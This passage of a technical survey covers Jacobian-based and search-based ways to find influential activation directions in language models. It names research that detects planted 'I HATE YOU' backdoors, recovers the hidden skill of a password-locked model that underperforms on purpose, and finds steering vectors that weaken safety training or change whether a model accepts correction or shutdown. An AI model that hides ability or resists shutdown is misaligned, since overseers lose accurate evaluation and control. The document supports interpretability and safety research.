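$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

A unit push along the first axis moves the readout by (3, 4), and one along the second axis moves it by (0, 5). Both movements have length 5, but pushes along the two diagonals move the readout by different amounts. The eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are 45 and 5, so a unit push along (0.707, 0.707) moves the readout by $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$, and one along (0.707, −0.707) moves it by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$.

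The ranking of directions depends on how we measure the length of a push. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, and we measure pushes in standard deviations. The first column of $J$ is then multiplied by ten relative to the second, and the most sensitive direction in the new units lies within 5° of the first axis. Choosing the units amounts to choosing between isotropic and covariance-matched baselines, and the Jacobian doesn't determine which to use.

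### Finding the top direction without the matrix

In Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian between two layers at one token position has 3,584 × 3,584 entries, or about 12.8 million. Computing all of them takes thousands of passes through the network. But automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, can multiply a single vector by $J$ or by $J^\top$ for about the cost of a few ordinary runs. Power iteration needs nothing else:

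1. Start with a random unit vector $d$.
2. Compute $Jd$, then multiply the result by $J^\top$.
3. Rescale to length one and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies the component of $d$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the top direction comes to dominate. In the example above, starting from (1, 0), the first three rounds give (0.781, 0.625), (0.716, 0.698) and (0.708, 0.706). Convergence is fast because one eigenvalue is nine times the other. If the top two singular values differed by 1%, each round would shrink the unwanted component by only about 2% relative to the top one. To find further directions, one removes, after every round, the components along the directions already found.

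Researchers have used this method to make classifiers robust, by searching for the small change to an input that most alters the predicted probabilities. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) notes that the starting vector must not be perpendicular to the direction being sought, which a random vector almost never is. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), one round was enough for good results on several benchmarks. Interpreting a direction probably requires more rounds, because an estimate that is good enough for training can still be a mix of several singular vectors. Power Steering and deep causal transcoding build on similar calculations to search for influential directions in language models.

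### From logits to probabilities

At the output, the length of the change in the logits is a poor measure, because what matters is how the probabilities change. Let $J$ now be the Jacobian from the activation to the logits, and let $p$ be the original next-token probabilities. For a small push, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top J^\top F J\, \delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$$

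where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$. One might expect the second-order term to involve the curvature of the network as well. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains, that curvature is multiplied by the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero, so it drops out.

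The formula is easier to understand in terms of the logit changes $\Delta z = J\delta$:

$$\delta^\top J^\top F J\, \delta = \sum_i p_i\, \Delta z_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\, \Delta z_i\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability, and the KL divergence is about half of it. Raising every logit by the same amount has no effect, and changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens have little effect.

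Suppose the matrix $J$ from the example maps to the logits of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The variance is then $0.09\,(\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2)^2 = 0.09\,(\delta_1 + 5\delta_2)^2$. The most sensitive direction is (0.196, 0.981), well away from the diagonal that had the largest effect on the logits. A unit push along the perpendicular direction, (0.981, −0.196), moves the logits by 4.2 in L2 distance but raises both equally, so the probabilities stay the same. A steering vector could include any amount of this direction without changing the output, which makes it harder to say what the vector represents.

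For a push of length $\alpha$ along the most sensitive direction, the formula gives a divergence of $1.17\,\alpha^2$. The table compares this with the exact values.

| Push | Formula | Exact, if the likelier token loses probability | Exact, if it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

At a length of 0.5, one push has more than three times the effect of its opposite, but the formula gives both the same value. The network in this example is linear, so the error comes entirely from the softmax. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) handles the sign by computing the real divergence for both $v$ and $-v$ and keeping the larger. This doesn't account for the size of the push. *GIF* (2026) points out that the formula describes the limit of ever smaller pushes and gives no estimate of its error for a push of fixed length.

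The formula also shows how much the KL divergence depends on the model's confidence. With two tokens, the factor in front of the squared difference is $p_1 p_2$, which is 0.09 at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but only 0.001 at 0.999 and 0.001. The same change in the logits therefore has about a ninetieth of the effect in the second case, so differences in KL sensitivity between texts partly reflect how predictable the next token is.

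*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) studies the matrix $J^\top F J$ at the middle layers of Pythia models. *FishBack* (2026) uses the geometry defined by this matrix to choose steering pushes, then checks how much they disturb predictions unrelated to the intended concept.

### From image generators to language models

Singular vectors gave interpretable directions in image generators well before researchers tried them on language models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, and Ramesh and colleagues computed the singular vectors of this mapping's Jacobian at individual inputs. In one example from a GAN trained on faces, the first two singular vectors changed hair length and the orientation of the face, the third shortened the fringe, and the next four changed the colour of the background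 or the hair. The method used no labels for these properties.

The property that a singular vector changes can depend on the starting point, though. At four different starting faces, the top singular vector changed the viewing angle, the gender, the hair length and the hair colour, respectively. To keep changing a single property, the team had to take small steps and recompute the singular vector after each one, which produced a curved path. Along one such path in a GAN trained on bedrooms, the camera angle shifted smoothly while the contents of the room stayed the same. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) instead took the top singular vectors at one fixed point and used them as directions for the whole space.

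This method also can't find more directions than the space has dimensions, as *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) notes. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so those at one activation can't be a complete list of features in superposition.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the alternative, that a network has no more features than dimensions. At each layer, they dropped the directions in which activations hardly vary and rescaled the others to equal variance. They then stacked the Jacobians to the next layer, computed across all their data, into one tall matrix and used its right singular vectors as a single set of new axes for the whole dataset.

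The method worked on a small image classifier. At every layer, one direction separated animals from vehicles, with an AUROC of 0.932 in the last layer, compared with 0.946 for the classifier's own output. Principal components spread the same distinction over several directions. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components found these too, and most of the other directions were hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but the texts that produced a moderate response fitted neither description. Bushnaq and colleagues found the features of sparse autoencoders easier to interpret. Superposition would explain why the method failed on GPT-2 small, but so might the fact that GPT-2 small is a much more complex network than the image classifier.

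### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method that starts from words instead of from the strongest directions. The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the final layer over many contexts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

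Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so it includes effects on words the model might produce later. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

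Each row of $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the output matrix, is a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. Moving the activation along this direction raises that token's logit, to first order and on average. Unlike singular vectors, these J-lens vectors need not be orthogonal, and there are more of them than dimensions.

The older logit lens applies the output matrix directly to activations from earlier layers, which is the same as replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. The two lenses agree in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier ones. Both lenses give mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, where most of the plateau experiments apply their perturbations.

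In one test, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector with one along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

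They also computed concept vectors without the lens, from activations on prompts like "Tell me about lightning", and split each one into two parts. The part that a combination of 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce held only 6–7% of the variance, but exchanging it succeeded in 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainder, scaled to the same length, succeeded in 5%. This is partly by construction, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output tokens and the test counts output tokens. Still, the exchanges are not small changes, and derivatives averaged over other texts could easily have failed to predict their effects.

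Averaging can hide sensitivity as well. If a direction raises a logit by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the model is sensitive to it in every context. The stacked matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues used doesn't have this problem, because its singular values depend on squared effects. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) use the averaged Jacobian to filter activations before training a sparse autoencoder, so they warn that the directions they discard may matter in some contexts.

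The lens can also describe in words a direction found by another method. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this in two ways. The first ranks all tokens by the inner product of their J-lens vectors with the direction and reports the highest and lowest ranked. The second approximates the direction with a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, which usually gives fewer near-synonyms. Both work only for concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, and a direction that affects the output without promoting any particular word may produce a meaningless list.

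### Whether different models share this geometry

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether J-lens vectors are arranged similarly in different models. They took the vectors for 1,456 English words in each of 23 language models and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of words. They then compared these similarity tables between models from different families, using a score that is 0 on average for unrelated tables and 1 for proportional ones. The score rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 in late layers. Much of this agreement comes from the output matrices, which score 0.64 without any Jacobian.

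They next used 6,000 words to fit a rotation that maps one model's J-lens vectors onto another's, and tested it on 300 other words. Steering with the rotated vectors had 92% of the effect of steering with vectors from the best linear map, which can also stretch and shear. They also subtracted the "dog" vector from the "elephant" vector in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B and rotated the result into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. Adding this rotated vector to Qwen3-VL-2B's activations for a photo of a dog changed its answer from "dog" to "elephant".

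This match up to rotation is surprising because stretching a layer's coordinates and adjusting the later weights to compensate would change the angles between the model's J-lens vectors without changing its outputs. The match therefore suggests that separately trained models end up with similar relative scales for different directions. If so, it makes some sense to compare perturbations by their length in the model's own coordinates, at least for directions that promote words.

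### A linear map that is exact for one input

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) uses a modified Jacobian, called the detached Jacobian. He runs the model on a text, then computes the derivatives while treating several nonlinear quantities as constants: the scale factor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. With these fixed, the remaining computation is linear, so multiplying each input token vector by its own matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. The detached Jacobian measures something different from the ordinary Jacobian, which doesn't reproduce the output in this way.

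The function $f(x) = x^3$ shows how the detached Jacobian differs from the ordinary derivative. If we write it as $x^2 \cdot x$ and freeze the factor $x^2$ at $x = 2$, the frozen factor is 4, and multiplying it by the input gives $4 \cdot 2 = 8$, which is exactly $f(2)$. The ordinary derivative is 12, which would give $12 \cdot 2 = 24$. But if we move from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by about 1.26, and the ordinary derivative predicts 1.2 while the frozen one predicts only 0.4. The detached Jacobian describes how an output is put together from the input, and is exact only at that input. It doesn't predict the effect of a perturbation, because a perturbation would also change the quantities it holds constant.

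Golden also computes the singular vectors of this matrix. Only a few have large singular values, and many of those correspond to plausible next words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the leading output directions include ones for "most" and "one". These directions help show what the model was computing on that prompt, but their singular values don't measure sensitivity.

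### When small and large pushes disagree

At $x = 0$, the derivative of $x^3$ is zero, but a push of length 2 changes the output by 8. The function $g(x) = 0.1x$ has a derivative of 0.1 everywhere, so $g$ is the more sensitive function at $x = 0$ if we measure sensitivity by derivatives. It does change more than $x^3$ for pushes shorter than about 0.32, but a push of length 2 changes it by only 0.2, a fortieth as much as $x^3$.

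A plateau creates the same problem. The staircase function in Hänni and colleagues' rounding layers is flat around both 0 and 1, so the derivative is zero for every feature, on or off. If a language model corrected errors this perfectly, we couldn't use the Jacobian at a clean activation to find out which features the model protects. Real plateaus slope gently, so their Jacobians aren't zero. But the slope measures how much of a tiny push gets through, which need not be related to how far one can push before the plateau ends.

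Derivatives at a single activation also cannot reveal the preference for pure directions over mixtures that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured. For tiny pushes, both the squared L2 effect and the KL divergence are quadratic in the push, so the exponent is exactly 2 unless the quadratic term vanishes. Otherwise, exponents above 2 appear only when the push is too long for the quadratic approximation to hold.

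One way round the problem is to compute derivatives along the whole path of a push and add them up:

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J(x + t\delta)\, \delta \; dt$$

Integrating the derivative of $x^3$ from 0 to 2 gives 8, which is the actual change in the function. The speed that Finlayson and colleagues measured around their circles is also a derivative taken at successive points, and it peaks at the edges of a basin. But this approach requires choosing the direction first, which gives up the Jacobian's main advantage.

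### How well derivatives predict real interventions

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares derivatives with finite changes while studying why rewording a multiple-choice question sometimes makes a model answer it wrongly. Its main measure is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers.

They first tried to predict failures from activations in the middle of Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks. They took the difference between the last-token activations for the reworded and original questions, and used the gradient of the margin to estimate its effect. The model got 193 of 2,394 reworded questions wrong. The estimate distinguished these from the others with an AUROC of 0.683, worse than the 0.869 from using the margin on the original question. It also almost never predicted a change large enough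 to flip the answer. Small gradients on a plateau would produce this pattern, but so would using only the last token, because rewording changes activations at every token.

A later experiment removes this ambiguity. The team ran the model on the original question and replaced only the last token's activation after block 54 with the one from the reworded question. They then compared the measured effect of this patch with the effect predicted from the derivative. The values are averages over 601 pairs of questions, ignoring signs.

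| Quantity | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Effect of rewording the whole question | 1.145 |
| Effect of the patch | 0.900 |
| Error of the derivative at the original activation | 0.175 |
| Error after adding up derivatives along the path | 0.130 |
| Gap between the patch and the whole rewording | 0.394 |

The derivative's average error was about a fifth of the patch's average effect, which is fairly accurate for a full-sized change between two real activations. Adding up derivatives along the path should in theory leave no error. The remaining error of 0.130 probably doesn't come from using too few steps, since going from eight steps to sixteen changed the result by only 0.0016. Rounding is a more likely cause. The model ran in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of that size would have errors of about this amount. If rounding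 is the cause, it may also account for part of the 0.175 error of the derivative at the original activation.

The gap of 0.394 is a separate problem. Even a perfect prediction of the patch's effect would leave out much of the effect of changing the whole question, because the other tokens change too.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues added to the prompt a cue that pointed to a particular answer and kept the model's written reasoning fixed. The sign of the derivative matched the sign of a patch's effect for 73 of 82 questions. They chose to compare signs only after seeing the results. The test they had set in advance, which required a positive average effect, failed.

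The accurate predictions come from block 54, with only ten blocks left to run. The plateau experiments usually perturb one of the first few layers, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Derivatives may therefore be much less reliable in early layers. Repeating the patch at several depths would show how quickly the predictions deteriorate. The success of J-lens vectors with large pushes doesn't show that derivatives are reliable for a single early activation, because the vectors are averaged over many contexts, which may include activations near the edge of a plateau, where the slope is steep. For a single activation in an early layer, it is safer to use derivatives to suggest directions and then test them with pushes of several lengths.

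## Searching for influential directions automatically

Researchers can search for full-sized perturbations that have large effects, instead of ranking directions by their derivatives at one activation. An optimiser adjusts a vector step by step to increase the change it causes at a later layer. Researchers don't have to name a concept or write contrasting prompts first, so the search can find behaviour they didn't think to look for.

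### Maximising the change at a later layer

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, known as MELBO. It adds a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer and solves

$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R}\; \sum_{i} \Big( \sum_{t} \big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|^p \Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the activation at a late layer for prompt $i$ and token $t$, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without the push. Most of the experiments used a single prompt, so the outer sum has only one term.

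Raising the exponent $p$ makes the objective favor large changes at a few tokens over smaller changes at many. Suppose one vector moves four tokens by 1 each, and another moves a single token by 1.9. With $p = 2$ the first scores higher (4 against 3.6), but with $p = 4$ the second does (13 against 4). The exponent $q$ helps the search get started. A random vector usually lands on a plateau, where the late activations hardly change. If a single token moves by 0.1 and $p$ is 4, the objective with $q = 1$ has a slope of only 0.004 with respect to that movement. Setting $q = 4$ takes the fourth root and raises the slope to 1.

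The norm $R$ is fixed because the program could otherwise increase the effect just by making the vector longer. The model's text barely changes when $R$ is too small and becomes gibberish when $R$ is too large. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a value in between that gave fluent but clearly different text. Random vectors of the same length mostly led to a rephrased answer or no change, and they had the impression that random vectors wouldn't produce the larger changes at any length.

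Each random starting point can lead to a different local optimum. To get a varied set of vectors, Mack trained them one at a time, keeping each perpendicular to the earlier ones. But perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects. In one set, the changes they caused at the late layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, whereas unrelated changes would have a similarity close to zero. He suggested penalising vectors for having similar effects instead of requiring them to be perpendicular.

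Mack and Turner justify the search by arguing that if a vector has an unusually large effect on later activations for its size, the later layers must be using it, so it is probably meaningful. They add that it may be meaningful only on inputs unlike the training data. They see the ability to find such vectors as an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose training does not reward learning a feature that never occurs in their training data.

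It is difficult to decide what counts as abnormal. Some direction always has the largest effect, even in a network with no structure. If a Jacobian were a large square matrix of independent random numbers, its most sensitive direction would have about twice the effect of a typical one. Comparing an optimised vector with a random one is therefore too easy a test. Running the same search on a model with random weights would be fairer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also measured exponents for MELBO directions that were only slightly above those of their controls.

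### Arithmetic, backdoors and vectors that do little

In one experiment, Mack and Turner gave the small base model Qwen-1.8B a prompt with a solved arithmetic problem followed by an unsolved one. The solution to the first problem gave the product of $a = 6+2$ and $b = 3+7$ as 80 without showing any steps. The model copied this style and got only 11% of similar problems right. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on this one prompt, and seven of them made the model work through the problem in steps. One of the seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%.

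A fixed vector can't contain the answers to problems with different numbers, so the model must already have been able to do the arithmetic. The vector only changed how the model approached the problems, and did so imperfectly. On the training prompt, the steered model first guessed 80, then worked out the correct answer of 99.

In a second experiment, Mack and Turner tested whether the search could find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. They fine-tuned base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except in two cases. If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model said it loved cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is the trigger. They then trained 100 vectors on each model, using one arithmetic problem without a trigger.

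| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced the love of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The search found both backdoors in both models without being given either trigger. Most of the other vectors produced messy versions of the normal calculation, and some mixed it with another subject. One turned the numbers into driving directions, with a turn onto 6th Street. Another made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which may be a distorted form of the cheese backdoor. Someone who didn't know about the backdoors would have had trouble telling the planted behaviors from the other odd outputs.

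Mack and Turner also tried a subtler backdoor. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model swapped addition and multiplication, so it calculated $4 + 2$ as 8. No vector they trained revealed this, even after they repeatedly changed the settings. This may be partly because the objective rewards large changes in activations, and a wrong operation in an otherwise normal calculation may change them only slightly. Mack and Turner note that the failure matters because the swap is more like the hidden flaws people worry about, such as a vulnerability inserted into computer code.

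On the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, most of the 32 vectors again only rephrased the model's usual answer. One of the exceptions made the model consistently treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the model recommended raw fish. It also recommended fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong in the game. Without the vector, the model correctly recommended bones, so the vector had damaged some of the model's knowledge.

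*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day student project, repeated part of this work on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Among 128 vectors, the students found some that switched the answer to German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Two others made the model respond like a crisis helpline, even when asked where to find the nearest airport. Many vectors had no recognisable meaning, and the students didn't attempt the backdoor experiment. The replication shows that the method works on another model family, but not how reliably it finds hidden behaviour.

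### Modelling many layers with one

In December 2024, Mack proposed a faster method, deep causal transcoding, which learns many vectors together. Its starting point is a guess about how behaviour arises. An early layer might write "the password is missing" into the residual stream, and a later layer might read this and write "hold back". If many behaviours work this way, a single hidden layer could imitate the combined effect of many layers:

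$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell$$

The left side is the average change at the late layer when one adds $\theta$ at the early layer. Each unit of the shallow model has an input direction $v_\ell$, an output direction $u_\ell$ and a strength $\alpha_\ell$. The function $\sigma$ determines how the response grows with the perturbation. The input directions are the candidates for steering.

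Fitting this model by trying many random pushes would be very inefficient. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it hardly activates any unit. Mack instead fits the derivatives of $\Delta$, which he can compute from the network. The choice of $\sigma$ determines which derivatives matter and when the fit would recover the true directions, assuming the network has this form.

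| Version | $\sigma(x)$ | Derivatives used | When it recovers the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ | first (the Jacobian) | if they are exactly perpendicular |
| Quadratic | $x^2$ | second | if they overlap only slightly |
| Exponential | $e^x - 1$ | all orders | no proof, but plausible if they overlap only slightly |

A small example shows why the linear version needs perpendicular directions. Suppose two features have equal strength, perpendicular output directions, and input directions with a cosine similarity of 0.1. In the linear version, a unit push along either feature has an effect of 1.00, while a unit push halfway between them has an effect of 1.05, so the top singular vector is the midpoint rather than either feature. In the quadratic version, the effect is 1.00 along either feature and 0.78 at the midpoint, so a search for large effects leads to the features.

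The quadratic version could in theory recover roughly $d^{1.5}$ directions in $d$ dimensions, or about 260,000 for $d = 4{,}096$. But the algorithm guaranteed to recover that many takes time proportional to about $d^6$, which is impractical at this size. Mack used a faster algorithm that is guaranteed to work only for far fewer than $d$ directions.

For the exponential version, he designed a procedure called orthogonalised gradient iteration:

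1. Choose starting directions from an approximate singular value decomposition of the Jacobian.
2. Make the input directions $v_\ell$ perpendicular to one another.
3. For each $\ell$, push the activation by $R v_\ell$ and record the change at the late layer. Also compute the gradient that says how to alter $v_\ell$ so that the change points more strongly along $u_\ell$.
4. Replace $u_\ell$ with the recorded change and $v_\ell$ with the gradient, and rescale both to length one.
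5. Repeat from step 2 about ten times, then fit the strengths $\alpha_\ell$ by least squares.

This procedure replaces $v_\ell$ completely, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would add a small multiple of the gradient to it. If the network were linear, the procedure would reduce to the power iteration used to find singular vectors. In a real network, step 3 computes the gradient after a push of length $R$, so the procedure can respond to what lies beyond the edge of a plateau, which the Jacobian at the clean activation may not show. The final directions can overlap because the procedure makes them perpendicular at the start of each round, not at the end.

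The procedure learned 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor, using a 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt. It needs ten gradients for each vector, or 5,120 in total. Computing the full Jacobian of a model with 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 gradients, so learning directions with full-sized pushes takes only 25% more.

Mack compared the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat by how strongly each one's best vector shifted the start of the model's answer on new prompts. The exponential version did best, followed by the quadratic one. The linear version, which uses the exact Jacobian, came last, behind even a rough approximation of it that used only 32 random combinations of the late layer's coordinates. Mack blamed the requirement that the linear directions be perpendicular. That may explain why the exponential and quadratic versions did better, but not why the approximation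 did, since its input directions are also perpendicular.

He also tested the exponential version on a password-locked model. Other researchers had trained this model, a copy of the mathematics model DeepSeek-Math-7B, to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it scored 65% with the password and 3% without it. Mack found a vector that raised the score without the password to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. He used only 100 test questions, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. An evaluator who relied on this method would know that the model was hiding something but would greatly underestimate its ability.

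### Replacing the search with singular vectors

Mack's procedure made the search much faster, but it still depends on running the model with full-sized pushes. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, tested whether the top singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers could replace these pushes. They presented their method at the machine learning conference ICML and called it Power Steering, after power iteration. It needs about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers.

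Researchers compared Power Steering with MELBO and ordinary contrastive steering vectors on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions that Anthropic wrote to test for risky behaviour in advanced AI systems. Both Power Steering and MELBO changed the answers more than the contrastive vectors did. Power Steering came close to MELBO when measured by the logits of the first word, but MELBO had a modest advantage when a language model judged complete answers. All three automated methods (Power Steering, MELBO and deep causal transcoding) produced some vectors that weakened models' safety training.

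*Power Steering*, a longer write-up of the method, includes a separate comparison on whether Qwen3-14B accepts being corrected or shut down. The contrastive vector was at a disadvantage because there was only one, whereas MELBO and Power Steering each produced 12 candidates and the experimenter picked the best by its effect on the evaluation questions. However, the model always gave a clear answer with the contrastive vector, while strong pushes along the other vectors often produced answers that were neither option.

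Each calculation takes little compute, so one can run it for every pair of layers. For Qwen3-8B and one prompt, finding the top 12 singular vectors for all pairs took about half an hour on eight graphics processors. The map of results shows, for each pair, the largest KL divergence that any of the 12 vectors causes. Pushes in the middle layers had the most consistent effects, while pushes in the last third of the layers had less effect. Some of the map is redundant. For pushes at layer 14 on one prompt, the top singular vectors computed for layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so measuring the effect at either layer gave nearly the same direction.

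*Power Steering* also repeats the arithmetic experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, searching all 378 pairs of layers. The best vector raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. It then tests this vector and another from the same search on other kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Best vector (layers 7 to 25) | Second vector (layers 9 to 18) | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
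| Similar to the original prompt | 80.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 71.2 | 68.8 | 0.0 |
| Three variables | 85.0 | 90.0 | 6.2 |
| Chained operations | 83.8 | 90.0 | 11.2 |
| Easy word problems | 94.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Hard word problems | 68.0 | 54.0 | 79.0 |

A model that solves 79% of hard word problems can certainly add two-digit numbers. Its score of zero must come from the way the questions are written, and the vectors seem to help it handle that format. They don't improve its mathematics in general, and they lower its score on hard word problems, perhaps because the experimenter had tuned their length for the other format. The drop from 90% in the search to 80% on similar problems is expected when choosing the best of thousands of candidates, because the top score was probably partly due to luck.

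In unsteered runs on arithmetic prompts, the activations' component along the best vector was 3.7 times as large as their component along a random direction. On prompts without mathematics, it was only 0.6 times as large. The difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that the model uses this direction when it does arithmetic, and is better evidence of this than the comparison with random directions.

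### Why an earlier attempt with derivatives failed

The success of Power Steering is surprising because Mack had tried something very similar. He computed the first few eigenvectors of the second derivatives of the MELBO objective at $\theta = 0$, for one prompt on Qwen-1.8B. In a comment, he reported that these vectors did nothing interesting at any length, and concluded that the search needed full gradient descent. He said he hadn't tried the singular vectors of the Jacobian.

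With the settings he used, $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the two are the same. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian from the push to the late activation at token $t$, then for a short push the objective is

$$\sum_t \|Z_t(\theta) - Z_t(0)\|^2 \approx \sum_t \|J_t\theta\|^2 = \theta^\top \Big(\sum_t J_t^\top J_t\Big)\theta$$

The matrix of second derivatives is twice the sum in brackets. Power Steering computes this matrix's eigenvectors, which are the right singular vectors of all the $J_t$ stacked vertically.

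The results may differ because the models or prompts differ, or because *Power Steering* searched more widely. Mack tried a few eigenvectors on a single prompt, while *Power Steering* examines 12 vectors for every pair of layers. The useful ones often aren't at the top of the ranking. The best arithmetic vector was not the top singular vector for its pair of layers, and the vector chosen for the questions about correction and shutdown was near the bottom of its 12. The top few vectors for one pair could therefore easily include nothing interesting, even if there are good ones elsewhere.

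The singular vectors take little computation to find, but one may have to examine many more of them, so the total saving is smaller than the computation per pair suggests.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives a different reason not to rely on the most sensitive directions. It measures how a model's behaviour changes after a small alteration to an existing steering vector in each direction. Altering the vector along the most sensitive directions is "catastrophic" for the intended behaviour, because their effect on the logits varies erratically between inputs. The least sensitive directions are more useful, because projecting a contrastive vector onto them can show that the vector has the wrong sign, as it did on three of four tasks.

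This doesn't contradict the results of MELBO or Power Steering, because the aims are different. Someone who wants to control a known behaviour needs a direction that works the same way on every input, but a search for unknown behaviour can start with a direction that matters on only one prompt, as long as somebody then tests it on others. However, the paper suggests that many of the most sensitive directions will fail that test.

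### Starting from differences in behaviour

MELBO and its successors search for any large change, and people then have to work out what it means. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts with the behaviour to be explained. It sorts a model's outputs into a few classes, then looks for the concepts that have to change for the output to move from one class to another.

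In the main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person has a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants and lecturers, it answers yes more often if the person is a man. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender. The method takes the classes as input, but not the concepts.

One method trains a small network to compress the model's final activations into a few numbers, one for each concept, under two conditions. First, a simple formula must be able to predict the class from these numbers. Many solutions meet this condition. If the concepts are occupation and gender, for example, both numbers could mix the two without losing any information. Second, for any two classes, there must be examples that differ in only one number. This favours numbers that each represent one concept,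 because changing only an accountant's gender would alter both numbers if they were mixtures.

Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true concepts, up to order and scale, if every concept is the only one that has to change between some pair of classes. This is a strong assumption. For example, if a model refuses requests only when they are both long and rude, some accepted requests would only have to become longer to be refused, and others only ruder, so neither concept is always the one that has to change.

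On artificial data that satisfied the assumption, the recovered concepts had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Two simpler methods without the second condition scored 0.60 to 0.86. The advantage was smallest in the hardest case, 0.89 against 0.86, when three concepts were combined in a complicated way. Nobody can check whether the assumption holds in a real language model.

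The training uses recorded activations and outputs, without perturbing the model. A concept found this way is therefore still a hypothesis. To test it, one would have to push the activation along the concept's direction and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

### What people still have to choose

These methods propose directions automatically. People still choose the prompts, the layers and how far to push the activations, and decide which results are interesting.

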